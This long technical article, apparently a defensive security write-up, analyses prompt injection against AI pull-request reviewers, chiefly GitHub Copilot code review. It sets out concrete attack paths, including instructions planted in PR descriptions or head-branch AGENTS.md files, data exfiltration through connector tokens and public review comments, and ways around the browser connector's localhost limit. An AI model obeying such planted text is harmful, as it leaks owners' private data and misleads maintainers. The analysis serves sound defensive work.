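# Connectors and credentials in AI code review: security risks and prompt injection through pull requests

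## How an AI code reviewer works, and why text in a pull request can redirect it

An AI code reviewer is a program, built around a language model, that reads a proposed change to a software project and comments on it, often before any person has looked. Most software teams keep their code in a repository on a hosting service such as GitHub or Microsoft's Azure DevOps. To change the code, a developer edits it on a separate branch and then opens a pull request, which asks the project to merge that branch (the head branch) into an existing one (the base branch). The pull request has a title, a description, a thread of comments, and the changed lines, called the diff. Colleagues used to be the only readers of pull requests, but now a code-review agent, a language model that can also call tools, often reads them too.

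On a public project, anyone with an account can copy the repository (a fork) and propose a change from the copy. A stranger can therefore choose much of what the agent reads. The agent runs with the project's credentials, and increasingly with connectors, which give it tools for outside systems such as an issue tracker or a web browser. If the model treats a sentence in the stranger's pull request description as an instruction from its operator, it may follow that instruction using the project's credentials. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

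AI code review is already common. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reported in March 2026 that use of its own reviewer, Copilot code review, had grown tenfold since its launch the previous April and accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site. More than 12,000 organisations had it review every pull request automatically. GitHub's May guide, *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, repeated the tenfold and one-in-five figures but referred to reviews that "involve an agent", so the two shares may not count the same thing. Use of AI-assisted review rose by over 90% in a year, according to *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, @IT's Japanese summary of GitHub's October 2026 Octoverse report. Agents also write much of what the reviewers read. They started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according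 to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. All of these figures are GitHub's own counts of activity on its platform.

### One pull request, from opening to comment

When someone opens a pull request, pushes a new commit to it or leaves a comment, the platform can start an automated review by running a workflow, a scripted series of steps stored in the project's repository. GitHub's system for running workflows is GitHub Actions. Some reviewers run only when a person requests them, and others start automatically. GitHub documents both options for Copilot, along with a setting that repeats the review after every push. With that setting on, an attacker whose first attempt fails can trigger another review by pushing again.

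The workflow runs on a temporary computer called a runner, which GitHub supplies for the length of the job, though a company can use its own machines. Copilot's reviewer gathers its context on such runners, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture*.

A program on the runner then assembles the prompt, which is everything the model will read. It starts with the vendor's standing instructions for a reviewer, followed by the pull request's title, description, diff and often the earlier comments. Copilot also reads linked issues and pull requests, so the prompt can contain text by people who had no part in the change. The prompt also includes instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which a project sets out its conventions for any agent that works on it. GitHub (2026) added automatic reading of AGENTS.md to Copilot's reviews in June. Copilot takes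 these files from the head branch, so an author can test new guidance in the same pull request that proposes it, and can also supply the guidance Copilot uses to judge the author's own work.

The model's first reply may be a request to use a tool, such as one that opens another file, searches the repository or looks up a ticket. The program on the runner carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and sends it all back to the model, which decides what to do next. This repeats until the model writes its findings. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) gives an example of why vendors want reviewers to have tools. One reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but a file outside the diff showed that the app already handled the case, so Copilot had grounds to drop the warning.

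At the end, the program posts the review on the pull request, usually as comments on particular lines. On a public repository, anyone can read them. Some products also add a verdict, and a project can choose to let Copilot's approval satisfy its rule that someone must approve a change before it merges.

Since late 2026, Copilot has run several reviewers on each change. The cheapest tier uses four and publishes a finding when enough of them agree. The most thorough uses eight reviewers across three models, plus another to check and combine their findings. GitHub chose this design because it catches more bugs. On 219 proposed changes from open-source projects, at a budget of $3 per review, two models together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%. The benefit against hostile text is much less clear. Voting could stop a planted comment from being published,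 but it happens after the reviewers have read the text, so it can't undo a request that one of them has already sent through a tool.

### Tokens, secrets and the choice of trigger

An AI reviewer can have access to several credentials. GitHub issues each workflow run a token, GITHUB_TOKEN, that lets the job read the repository and, if its permissions allow, post comments or push commits. Secrets are credentials the project has stored with GitHub for its workflows to use, such as the API key for the model or a password for the company's cloud servers. A connector adds its own token, issued by the issue tracker or other service it connects to. The project sets that token's permissions with the outside service, so tightening the workflow's GITHUB_TOKEN doesn't change them.

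Whether an outsider's pull request can reach these credentials depends mostly on the trigger, the event that starts the workflow. Under the `pull_request` trigger, GitHub runs the workflow file from the merge commit, which combines the base branch with the proposed change. When the change comes from a fork, a stranger controls that file and can make the runner do anything. GitHub therefore has rules about whose runs need approval, and it gives these runs a read-only token and withholds other secrets, so any stranger's code that does run has little to steal.

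Under this protection, a run cannot label or comment on the pull request that started it, because its token is read-only. GitHub (2021) gave this as its reason for adding a second trigger, `pull_request_target`. This trigger uses the workflow file from the base repository, which only the project's own people can edit, and GitHub trusts the run as much as a push by a collaborator. The run therefore gets the base repository's token, its secrets and access to the default branch's cache (GitHub, 2026).

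If such a workflow fetches the fork's code and executes it, the stranger's program runs with all of the workflow's access. GitHub calls this a "pwn request" and traces multiple supply-chain incidents to it. In June 2026 it released a version of its standard checkout component that blocks the common forms of this mistake, and it planned to extend the block to older supported versions in July. An earlier change, announced in GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), made these workflows always run from the default branch. Before that, an outdated workflow on another branch could still run after the maintainers had fixed the copy on the default branch.

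An AI reviewer needs a secret to reach its model and write permission to post comments, but a `pull_request` run from a fork has neither. A project that runs its own reviewer on outsiders' work therefore has a strong reason to use `pull_request_target` or a workflow that starts when somebody comments. The new guards against running a stranger's code don't help much here, because a prompt injection needs no code from the fork. The event itself includes the pull request's title and description, which the model reads.

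cynarski.dev's *Triggers and Privilege* (2026), a short reference page for workflow authors, sets out who can start what. The rows that matter most for reviewers are these:

| Trigger | Who can start it | Token | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, branch in the same repository | Collaborators | Read and write | Yes |
| `pull_request`, from a fork | Anyone | Read-only | No |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone with a fork | Read and write | Yes |
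| `issue_comment`, `issues` | Anyone | Read and write | Yes |

A project's settings can change the access listed in these rows. The workflow file can reduce the token's permissions. Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, notes that GitHub made the token's default permissions read-only in 2023, so older organisations and repositories need a closer look. Settings can also widen access. RunsOn, which sells runners, says the administrator of a private repository can choose to send write tokens and secrets to runs from forks. A reviewer hosted on a vendor's servers may not use these triggers at all. It works with the access the project granted when installing it.

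### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

When GitHub added connectors to Copilot's reviews in June, it argued that much of what a reviewer needs to know is in other tools, not in the diff (GitHub, 2026). The ticket explains why the change exists, and an incident report may explain why the old code looked odd.

Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to language models. An MCP server is a program that gives access to a system through a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The software around the model copies this list into the prompt. To use a tool, the model writes out the tool's name and inputs, and the software forwards the request to the server, which performs it with its own credentials. The software then adds the result to the prompt as text. The model can therefore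 use the system without needing to see the server's credentials.

This gives the reviewer two more kinds of text to read, the descriptions of the tools and the content they return. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that attackers can hide instructions in tool descriptions, and that a malicious server can imitate another server's tool names or change its tools after a person has approved them. In code review, the more likely problem is that a legitimate server returns malicious text, such as a ticket filed by a member of the public.

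Connectors that look harmless alone can also leak data when combined. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* describes a hypothetical agent that can read a company's internal articles through one connector and answer customer-support tickets through another. A customer files a ticket containing an instruction, and the agent copies an internal article into its reply. PromptArmor sells security for such systems and has an interest in raising alarm, but readers can follow the example without trusting the company. PromptArmor also points out that an agent can give data away through a search tool labelled "read-only", because the tool sends its query to a server whose operator can read it in the logs.

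### Why the model follows a stranger's text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text. That sequence includes the vendor's instructions, the project's guidance, the stranger's pull request description and the results of every tool call. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and the model has only learned in training to treat them as boundaries. Nothing in its architecture prevents a sentence in the description from influencing the output as a sentence in the instructions would.

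Databases had a similar problem when programs pasted users' input straight into commands. Engineers fixed it by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. That fix does not work for an AI reviewer, because it has to read a pull request's description for its meaning. If the author writes that a change deliberately drops support for an old browser, for example, the reviewer should stop reporting problems with that browser. A planted instruction can influence the reviewer in the same way, so the model has to judge which requests its operator would welcome. Training can improve that judgement but cannot guarantee that it is right.

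Models ignore many instructions planted in the text they read, so OWASP goes too far in stating that issue bodies, pull request descriptions, comments and web pages all become instructions when an agent reads them. Still, that seems to me the right assumption for whoever sets up the reviewer, because the attacker chooses the wording, can often rehearse against the same product in their own repository, and needs to succeed only once. Human readers may not notice the attempt, because the page they see can leave out text that the model receives.

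In such a case, the agent uses its legitimate access on behalf of an attacker who has none, so the attacker does not have to break in. Security engineers call this kind of agent a confused deputy, and OWASP applies the term to review bots that act on pull requests while holding an organisation's secrets. Access controls are a poor defence here because each request carries a valid token and comes from a program entitled to make it.

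Data theft requires untrusted text coming in, sensitive data within reach, and an action that affects the outside world, through which the attacker can get the data out. PromptArmor lists these three conditions and credits the idea to the developer Simon Willison, who calls them the "lethal trifecta". A code reviewer on a public project tends to meet all three as soon as it is installed, because it reads text from strangers, holds at least a token, and publishes text as its job.

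### Four questions, and an invented repository

The trifecta leaves out how much the agent may do unsupervised, which matters a good deal on a runner. Developers at their desks can have an agent ask before each tool call or let it proceed with auto-approve, but on a runner there is usually nobody to ask. GitHub's May 2026 guide describes the worst form, in which a workflow puts a pull request's text into a prompt, sends the model's output straight to the command line, and runs the whole thing with the permissions of GITHUB_TOKEN. Assessing any case of this kind therefore means asking what the attacker can write, what access the agent holds, what it can do without asking, and how the result gets back to the attacker.

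In an invented example, a small company maintains Tidebook, a public library that calculates tide tables. It runs an AI reviewer on `pull_request_target` so that newcomers get quick feedback. The workflow gives the agent a token that can comment and push commits, the key to the company's model account, and a connector to its private issue tracker, where customers report security holes. The agent's tools run without confirmation. A stranger opens a pull request that corrects a spelling mistake. In the description, the stranger also instructs the reviewer to copy the open security reports into its summary.

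The stranger can write the title, description, diff and comments, plus the instruction file if the reviewer reads it from the head branch. Tidebook's maintainers are most likely to forget the agent's access to the tracker, because the connector's token isn't in the workflow's list of permissions. The agent can use all its tools without asking for approval. It posts its result as a public comment under the pull request, where the stranger can read it. It could also send the result out in a commit, or in a web request if any of its tools can make one.

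Suppose Tidebook changes one thing at a time. Moving the workflow to `pull_request` ends the danger from forks, but the model key is a secret, so the reviewer can no longer run on outsiders' work. Disconnecting the tracker protects the security reports but leaves the model key and the token exposed. Giving the agent a read-only token stops it from pushing commits, but a later step must then post the review. If that step publishes whatever the model wrote, an attacker can still receive stolen data through the review. GitHub's guide recommends requiring a person's approval between analysis and execution for anything that touches production. Tidebook could require the same approval before publishing reviews, but it would lose the quick feedback it wanted. It could also limit automatic review to people with write access, although a stranger's text might still get in through a linked issue.

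Most of these repairs don't prevent one attack, in which the stranger ignores the security reports and tries to persuade the agent that a harmful change is a good one. This attack needs no private data and no way to send data back to the stranger, only an agent that reads the pull request's description. The damage depends on how much Tidebook's maintainers rely on the agent's verdict when they decide what to merge.

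## GitHub Copilot code review: what its default connectors and credentials can reach

Tidebook's maintainers wrote their own workflow and chose its permissions. Many projects instead use Copilot code review, which GitHub builds and runs with fairly cautious default permissions. The reviewer gets a read-only token for one repository, and its comments neither approve nor block a change. If an outsider planted an instruction in a pull request to a public project with these settings, the reviewer could mostly reveal only what is already public.

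Projects face more risk when they add to these defaults. In 2026, GitHub began automatically giving the reviewer access to connectors that a team had set up for GitHub's coding agent, a separate Copilot product that writes changes itself. Nearly all the details come from GitHub's own documentation and announcements, which describe how GitHub intends the product to work, and independent testing might find differences.

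### How the reviewer got its tools

On 5 March 2026, GitHub turned Copilot code review into an agent that can call tools during a review. Its built-in tools explore code. According to GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse*, the reviewer once had its own tools for listing directories and for searching and reading files, and GitHub later tried the tools it had built for Copilot's command-line version. The built-in tools are separate from connectors, so the reviewer can still read the whole repository even if a project disconnects every connector.

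GitHub added connectors and skills to code review as a public preview on 2 June. A skill is a folder of instructions that the agent reads when it has a particular kind of task, such as checking a database change. GitHub expected teams to connect issue trackers, documentation, service catalogues and incident tools. In the announcement, it told administrators that any connectors they had already configured for the coding agent would now apply to reviews.

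The changes that GitHub announced on 17 July both tightened and loosened the reviewer's security. The reviewer now ran behind a firewall by default, which limited the internet addresses it could contact, but it also began to read instruction files from the head branch instead of the base branch. On 29 July connectors and skills left preview. In its announcement, *Copilot code review*, GitHub confirmed that the GitHub connector and the Playwright connector, which drives a web browser, would be on by default, and promised that the reviewer's connector calls would be "limited to read-only".

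On 27 August, GitHub (2026) extended reviews to very large pull requests. It also extended automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, if the organisation allows reviews for people without a Copilot licence. Bots that update dependencies often copy a library's release notes into the pull request description, so the reviewer may read text by someone who has never visited the repository. On 1 September, GitHub let administrators authorise Copilot to approve changes. GitHub published its post on the move to several reviewers for each change on 30 November, according to Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026).

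### What the reviewer holds before anyone changes a setting

The GitHub connector gives the reviewer tools for looking up a project's data on GitHub. GitHub gives it a dedicated token with read-only access to the current repository. An injected instruction therefore can't make the reviewer use this token to push a commit, as it could with Tidebook's, or to open another private repository in the same organisation.

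GitHub does not list everything that "read-only access" to a repository includes. On a public project, issues and pull requests are public, but warnings about leaked passwords and draft security advisories are not. If the token can read those, an attacker could steal private data even from a public project with default settings. An administrator can find part of the answer in the log of a review session, which lists the connectors that started and the tools that the reviewer called.

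GitHub warns administrators that once they configure an MCP server, Copilot will use its tools without asking for approval. In the previous section's terms, every connector runs on auto-approve. An administrator chooses the connector and its tools once, and that choice applies to every pull request the reviewer reads.

People outside an organisation may also be able to start a review. By default, Copilot reviews a pull request only on request, but GitHub accepts requests from people whose Copilot licence comes from outside the organisation, such as a personal plan. People with a paid plan can also set Copilot to automatically review the pull requests they create. An administrator can restrict reviews to authorised users, for one repository or a whole organisation. Copilot then no longer appears as an available reviewer to anyone else, and outsiders' personal settings no longer trigger automatic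 reviews.

That setting is worth turning on for a public project, but a stranger's text can still reach the model in two ways. Automatic reviews that the project has configured still run, and a maintainer may reasonably request a review of a stranger's change.

### Two agents with one set of connectors

GitHub's coding agent, officially called Copilot cloud agent, writes code on a branch for tasks that people assign to it, then opens a pull request. Because it can change a repository, GitHub lets only people with write access start it and never shows it comments from anyone else. GitHub also removes hidden characters and HTML comments, which web pages don't display, from what people send it. The agent can push to only one branch, and it can't approve or merge a pull request. Even so, it leaked credentials in a 2026 attack called Comment and Control, which a later section describes.

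GitHub doesn't document the same input restrictions for the reviewer as for the coding agent. The main one, ignoring everyone without write access, would make the reviewer useless on outsiders' contributions. GitHub's *Application card*, which sets out the uses and limits of Copilot's agents, lists the pull request's title and body as part of the reviewer's prompt, with no condition about who wrote them. Its chapter on safety measures has a heading for the coding agent and one for the command-line tool, but none for code review. GitHub may well filter hidden characters for the reviewer too, since it has already built the filter, but it documents this only for the coding agent. The only limit it documents on the reviewer's input is that replies to the reviewer's own comments are excluded.

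Both agents nevertheless share one connector configuration for the repository, so any change an administrator makes to it affects both. Suppose a team connected its error-tracking service in April so that the coding agent could look up crash reports while fixing bugs. Only colleagues could direct that agent, so the team might reasonably have given the connector a broad key. From June, the same key also worked for an agent that reads strangers' pull requests. The administrator didn't have to do anything to cause this and might not have noticed.

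The credentials for added connectors come from secrets that administrators store for Copilot's agents. GitHub passes a secret to the connector configuration only if its name begins with COPILOT_MCP_. This prevents a careless reference from passing a password stored under another name to a connector, but it doesn't limit what a correctly named key can access in the connected service.

Every review also uses the same key, whoever opened the pull request. Some services let each person sign in through OAuth, a standard that gives a program access on behalf of a particular user, and then apply that user's permissions. Copilot's agents don't support connectors on remote servers that use OAuth. A connector to an issue tracker therefore uses a stored credential, and its requests to the tracker look the same whether the pull request came from a senior engineer or a new account.

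### The token that widens the GitHub connector

If a project depends on a shared library in another private repository, the reviewer can't use the default GitHub token to open the library and check how a function behaves. An administrator can solve this by creating a personal access token, which carries some or all of one person's access to GitHub, and storing it as COPILOT_MCP_GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN.

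For this, GitHub recommends a fine-grained token, which an administrator can limit to read-only access to chosen repositories. Older personal access tokens can cover every repository their owner can access. An administrator can also store the token for a whole organisation so that many repositories can use it. This saves work, but a public repository may then use a token created for private ones.

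GitHub's sample configuration for this wider access includes several groups of tools, among them tools for code-security findings, leaked secrets and web search. These tools can return only what the token permits. But an administrator who copies the sample and grants matching permissions gives the reviewer access to a list of the project's known weaknesses, which is some of the most useful information an attacker could get from it.

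Administrators can also turn connectors off for reviews alone. The setting, "Allow Copilot to use MCP tools when reviewing pull requests", is on by default. Turning it off stops the reviewer from calling any connector tools, including those of the default GitHub and Playwright connectors, while the coding agent keeps them. A team that set up its connectors only for the coding agent loses very little, but other teams lose the background information they wanted from their connected tools.

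### Whether "read-only" still holds when an administrator enables every tool

GitHub's setup guide seems at odds with its July promise of read-only calls. Administrators can enable every tool a server offers, and the guide explains how to remove the read-only restriction from the GitHub connector. GitHub strongly recommends listing specific read-only tools instead, but four of the guide's six sample configurations for other services, including Atlassian's issue tracker, enable every tool.

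The two are consistent if the configuration describes what a server may offer to either agent, and the reviewer gets only read access. With an issue tracker fully enabled, the coding agent could close a ticket, but the reviewer could only read it. The dates support this interpretation, since GitHub wrote that version of the guide during the preview, before it announced the limit. The announcement also refers specifically to calls that the reviewer makes. An administrator can reasonably treat the limit as the current rule for reviews.

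GitHub hasn't explained in its announcement how it decides which calls only read data, so it's unclear how it enforces the limit. MCP lets a server label its own tools as read-only. If GitHub relies on those labels, a badly written server could offer a tool that changes data but is labelled read-only. Administrators can avoid depending on the labels by giving the connector a key without write permission in the outside service, which will then reject any attempt to change data.

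A read-only limit also doesn't restrict how much data an agent can read, so the agent could still read every customer complaint in a tracker. PromptArmor's warning that search queries can leak data applies here too.

### Where the firewall stops

The firewall exists mainly to make data theft harder. It allows the agent to contact only addresses on a permitted list. It always permits the hosts that Copilot needs to work with GitHub. The default list adds package download sites, the authorities that issue web security certificates, and the hosts that supply browsers for the Playwright connector. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub posts a warning on the pull request with the blocked address and the command responsible.

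The firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its shell, the tool for running commands, and not MCP servers. If an injected instruction led the agent to send a file to an unknown website with a command, the firewall should block the request. The firewall would not apply if the agent passed the same data to a connector that can contact outside addresses, because the request would come from the connector's own process. The next section covers how much of the web the default browser connector can reach.

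Several connectors in GitHub's examples also download the newest version of a package each time they start. An attacker who took over such a package could run code outside the firewall with access to the connector's key, even if the reviewer read no hostile text. Administrators can reduce this risk by specifying an exact version in the configuration and updating it deliberately.

The firewall also doesn't cover setup steps, the commands that prepare the runner before the agent starts, for instance by installing software the project needs. A repository can have a separate setup file for reviews, but if it doesn't, GitHub uses the coding agent's file. Administrators who follow GitHub's setup guide for the Azure DevOps connector add a Microsoft cloud login to the coding agent's file. A review that uses this file would presumably start on a machine that is already logged in. An administrator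 who checked only the COPILOT_MCP_ secrets would miss this access. Adding a separate review setup file without the login would remove the access from reviews.

Self-hosted runners, the machines a company supplies itself, have no firewall, and GitHub warns that reviews on them continue as usual without it. Companies often run their own machines so that automated jobs can reach internal systems, so the firewall is missing in some of the places where an agent could reach the most. GitHub also acknowledges that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall even where it does run, and advises against treating it as a complete defence.

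By default, the firewall can be turned on or off in each repository, and each can have its own additional permitted addresses. To get the same protection everywhere, organisation owners have to take control of both settings. They can set different rules for the reviewer and the coding agent.

### When the author supplies the reviewer's instructions

Besides AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, Copilot reads its own repository-wide instruction file, files that apply only to particular folders, and a few others such as GEMINI.md. Until July 2026, it read these instructions from the base branch, which held only text the project had already accepted. A team whose authors trust each other may never notice a downside to the change.

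GitHub suggests using AGENTS.md to explain which patterns in the code are intentional and which parts need closer scrutiny. A hostile author could use the file to declare a dangerous pattern intentional in the same pull request that introduces it. The reviewer would have no obvious sign of trouble, since an honest team might write a very similar sentence.

Attackers can also put instructions in the pull request's description, but instruction files probably give them a better chance of success. The description is part of the work under review, so a well-trained model may be less likely to follow instructions there. Instruction files are given to the model as the project's own guidance, and developers train models to follow such guidance.

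Head-branch instructions can also encourage the reviewer to use connectors. GitHub says Copilot is more likely to consult a connector when custom instructions mention it, or when a pull request's description contains an identifier such as a ticket number. The pull request's author controls the description, and now the instructions too. An attacker who guesses a valid ticket number can prompt the reviewer to look up the ticket as a normal part of its work, without asking for anything the model would usually refuse. The attacker would still need to get the ticket's contents into the published comment.

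Changes to instruction files appear in the diff, so a colleague may spot them. But if pull requests are reviewed automatically, Copilot will probably finish before anyone looks. These changes deserve a human check before an AI review starts, and reviewing every pull request on arrival leaves no time for one.

GitHub's documentation doesn't say whether a stranger's fork can supply the instructions. It applies the head-branch rule to pull requests in general, and pull requests from forks also have head branches. But its example merges a feature branch into the main branch, as colleagues do within one repository, and it never mentions forks in connection with the rule. If the rule covers forks, any stranger can write the reviewer's instructions. Otherwise, only someone who can push to the repository can do so, such as a dishonest colleague or an attacker using a stolen account.

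Maintainers can safely test whether Copilot follows instruction files from forks. One of GitHub's sample instructions asks Copilot to write its reviews in Spanish. A maintainer could add that line to the instruction file in a fork, open a pull request from a second account, and see which language the review uses. Until a project has tested this on its own repository, it should assume that forks can supply instructions. GitHub has already changed the rule once, so the result may not stay valid. Even if Copilot ignores a fork's instruction file, the pull request's title and description still go into the prompt.

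Letting a stranger edit the runner's setup file would be more dangerous, because the file contains commands. GitHub doesn't list it among the files it reads from the head branch.

People with paid individual plans can also enable Copilot Memory, a preview feature that stores details Copilot has learned about a repository and uses them in later reviews. GitHub describes it only briefly in its overview of code review. If text in a stranger's pull request can influence what Copilot stores, a planted claim could affect its reviews of other people's code, even long after the original pull request is closed. Administrators should find out what the feature can store before relying on it in a project that accepts outside contributions.

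### What an injected instruction could read in four configurations

The table below shows what the documented permissions would allow in four configurations. The rows are inferences from those permissions, not test results. They assume that the model obeys the injected instruction and that the stolen text comes back in an ordinary review comment.

| Configuration | What the instruction could have the reviewer read | Who could see the comment |
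|---|---|---|
| Defaults, public repository | Code, issues and pull requests that are already public; possibly private security alerts, if the token covers them | Anyone |
| Defaults, private repository | That repository's private code, issues and pull requests | Everyone with access to the repository |
| Personal access token covering the whole organisation | Every repository the token covers, including private ones | Anyone, if the pull request is in a public repository; otherwise, everyone with access to that repository |
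| Issue tracker added, all tools enabled | Every ticket the stored key can open | Anyone, if the repository is public; otherwise, everyone with access to it |

With the default settings on a public repository, the likely harm is a misleading review. An attacker can already read the code, but might gain a good deal by getting Copilot to overlook a flaw.

On a private repository, anyone who can open a pull request can already read the code, so a review comment containing that code would tell them nothing new. Copilot can also read text written by people without access, such as release notes copied by a bot or a customer's message that a colleague pasted into an issue. Those people could plant an instruction but couldn't see the comment, so they would need another way to receive the code, such as a web request through a connector.

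Adding an organisation-wide token can expose private code through a pull request. Suppose Tidebook replaces its home-made workflow with Copilot and stores a token covering all its repositories, so that the reviewer can check how the public library fits with a private billing system. A stranger opens a pull request to the library that contains an instruction to quote a file from the billing system. The token lets the reviewer read that file, and the stranger can read the comments the reviewer posts on the pull request. Making the token read-only wouldn't help, because the attack uses it only to read. Tidebook would be safe from this attack if the token covered only repositories whose contents the company was willing to publish.

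Making a repository private reduces the audience but doesn't remove the problem. A contractor with access to only one repository could use the reviewer to obtain code from any repository the shared token covers.

The issue tracker poses the same risk, and a customer could also hide an instruction in a ticket that the reviewer later looks up during an unrelated review. If the July limit works as GitHub describes, the reviewer could not edit or delete tickets, even with every tool enabled. But it could still copy their contents into a public comment.

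GitHub's documentation does not describe a working exploit of the default configuration, but a vendor's manual is unlikely to include one, so someone may have published one elsewhere.

GitHub adds a note to each review comment that drew on a skill or connector, and the session log shows which connector tools the reviewer called. These would give administrators some evidence if something went wrong. The log is the better record, because a hostile instruction might cause a tool call without producing a comment. Both help only afterward, since the reviewer posts its comments without waiting for anyone to check them.

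### When Copilot's approval counts

A review can also influence what goes into the code. Maintainers can apply Copilot's suggested changes with a couple of clicks, or choose "Fix with Copilot" under one of its comments to pass the suggestion to the coding agent. GitHub keeps strangers' comments away from that agent, but a maintainer who uses this button may forward advice that a stranger's text has shaped. The maintainer does see the comment first and can edit the request before sending it.

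Copilot's approvals can remove that human check. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced an option to count them towards a project's merge rule. Every review now includes Copilot's opinion on whether the change is ready, but this affects merging only if an administrator has turned on approvals, which are off by default and still in public preview.

An enterprise can prohibit Copilot approvals everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations. An organisation can allow them in selected repositories or let each repository's administrators decide. Within a repository, administrators can specify which file paths Copilot may approve, for example allowing it to approve corrections to documentation but requiring a person to approve changes to anything that handles logins.

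If the author pushes new commits after Copilot has approved a change, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a person's, so an attacker can't get a harmless version approved and then swap in a harmful one. The rule doesn't help if Copilot approves a harmful version in the first place. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) and *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both found that attackers can lead AI reviewers to approve vulnerable changes, though neither tested Copilot.

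In its application card, GitHub tells customers to use Copilot to supplement human reviews, not to replace them. A project that requires one approval and accepts Copilot's has replaced human review for the changes Copilot approves. If the project requires two approvals, a person still has to review the change, but may do so less carefully after seeing that Copilot has approved it.

Path limits are the most useful protection for projects that want the feature anyway. The list of paths that require a person's approval should include instruction files, because changing them may also change how Copilot judges the rest of the pull request. It should also include files that list a project's dependencies, such as package.json. GitHub excludes these files from Copilot's reviews, so an attacker who adds a malicious package to one may not need to deceive Copilot. GitHub's documentation doesn't explain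 whether Copilot can still approve a pull request that contains such a file.

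## The browser connector: what a reviewer with a web browser can be made to do

One of the two connectors that GitHub turns on by default for Copilot reviews drives a web browser. GitHub first gave the browser to its coding agent, which could then open the web app it was changing, reproduce a bug, check its fix and post screenshots in the pull request. A reviewer can use a browser in much the same way to find faults that appear only when a page loads. But a browser fetches pages and runs their scripts, and Copilot's firewall doesn't cover the connector. The main safeguard is a rule that limits the browser to pages served from the runner.

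### What the connector lets a model do

The connector is Microsoft's Playwright MCP server. Playwright is a toolkit for testing websites automatically, and the server offers Playwright's functions to a language model as tools. When the model opens a page, the server loads it in a real browser and returns a text outline of the headings, links, buttons and form fields, taken from the description that browsers prepare for screen readers. Each item in the outline has a short reference, which the model passes to the click tool to press a button.

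According to Playwright's *Snapshots*, every tool that interacts with a page returns such an outline. Text from the page therefore enters the prompt at each step, whether or not the model called a tool to read it. The outline can also include invisible labels that web developers write for blind users, so a colleague looking at the same page may see nothing odd.

Playwright's *Capabilities* lists 24 core tools that the server's settings cannot turn off. Optional groups add more, including tools that read and edit cookies. Two of the core tools run code, one as a script inside the page and the other in the server's own process. Playwright's *Code Execution* describes the second as equivalent to remote code execution, which means that whoever controls its input can run programs on the server's machine.

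The table sorts the main actions by the harm they could do. It assumes that the browser can reach the site in question.

| Action | Could it change something on the site? | Could it send data out? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the page's text or take a screenshot | No | No |
| Open a page | Sometimes, if the site acts on the visit | Yes, in the address |
| Click, type or fill in a form | Yes | Yes |
| Upload a file | Yes | Yes |
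| Run a script in the page | Yes | Yes |
| Run code in the server's process | Yes, and on the runner as well | Yes |

When GitHub limited reviews to read-only connector calls, it didn't say which browser tools would remain. Its guide to the coding agent's connectors describes a browser that can read pages, interact with them and take screenshots. A strict limit should remove clicking, typing, uploading and both code tools from reviews. The reviewer presumably keeps the tool for opening pages, because it couldn't read any without it. An administrator can check a review's session log for the other tools, but a tool missing from the log may have been available but unused.

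A read-only rule is hard to apply to opening web pages. Some sites treat a visit as an action, as when opening a link in an email confirms a subscription. Every visit also sends the site a URL, which can contain any text the model put in it.

### What the localhost limit protects

By default, GitHub lets the browser open only pages hosted in Copilot's own environment, at localhost or 127.0.0.1, both of which mean the machine the browser is running on. GitHub states this limit in its guide to the coding agent, but it presumably applies to reviews too, because the coding agent and the reviewer share their connector configuration. An attacker therefore can't just tell the reviewer to visit an outside website, which would be the easiest way to give it more instructions and collect data from it.

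The limit depends on where a page is served, not on who wrote it. Suppose Tidebook's library comes with a demo page that draws a tide chart, and a stranger's pull request edits that page. If the reviewer opens the new version on the runner, the page's address is on localhost, but the stranger's text enters the reviewer's context as a tool result.

The stranger could have put the same sentence in the diff. But a web page's scripts can assemble the sentence while the page loads, so neither a colleague reading the diff nor a program scanning it would find the finished text. A project that filters pull requests for suspicious instructions would need to filter the browser's results too.

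All this requires a program on the runner to serve the page. The coding agent starts the app it is working on, but GitHub doesn't say whether the reviewer does. A project's setup steps might also start it. Many libraries and command-line tools serve no pages, so the default browser has very little to open in those projects.

### Whether a page's scripts can reach outside

Web pages routinely fetch images and data from other sites, and their scripts can send data there too. The guide doesn't explain how GitHub enforces the localhost limit, so it's unclear whether the limit prevents this. GitHub may use Playwright's list of allowed origins (an origin is roughly a site's address without the page name). That list restricts what the browser may request, so an ordinary request from a script to an outside host should fail.

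Playwright's *Configuration* calls its origin lists "convenience defenses to catch unintended access, not a security boundary". It adds that someone can deliberately work around the lists and that they do not affect redirects, which are a web server's instructions to the browser to go to a different address. The redirect exception matters for code review because whoever wrote the change may also have written the local server's replies, which could include redirects.

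According to Glama's *playwright-mcp-guarded*, another developer built a wrapper around the connector partly because of that disclaimer, but the wrapper still relies on the list to block disallowed sites. The code that checks such a list can also be wrong. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-300* records a flaw in browser-use, a separate library for browser agents, whose check read the wrong part of a web address. An attacker could use the flaw to reach localhost and internal services that the list was supposed to exclude.

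If GitHub relies on Playwright's list, the list would stop a careless script but probably not a determined attacker. A block at the network level would be much stronger. A maintainer can test the block by opening a pull request from a second account, with a page whose script contacts a server the maintainer owns, and then checking that server's log. The test is valid only if the session log shows that the reviewer opened the page.

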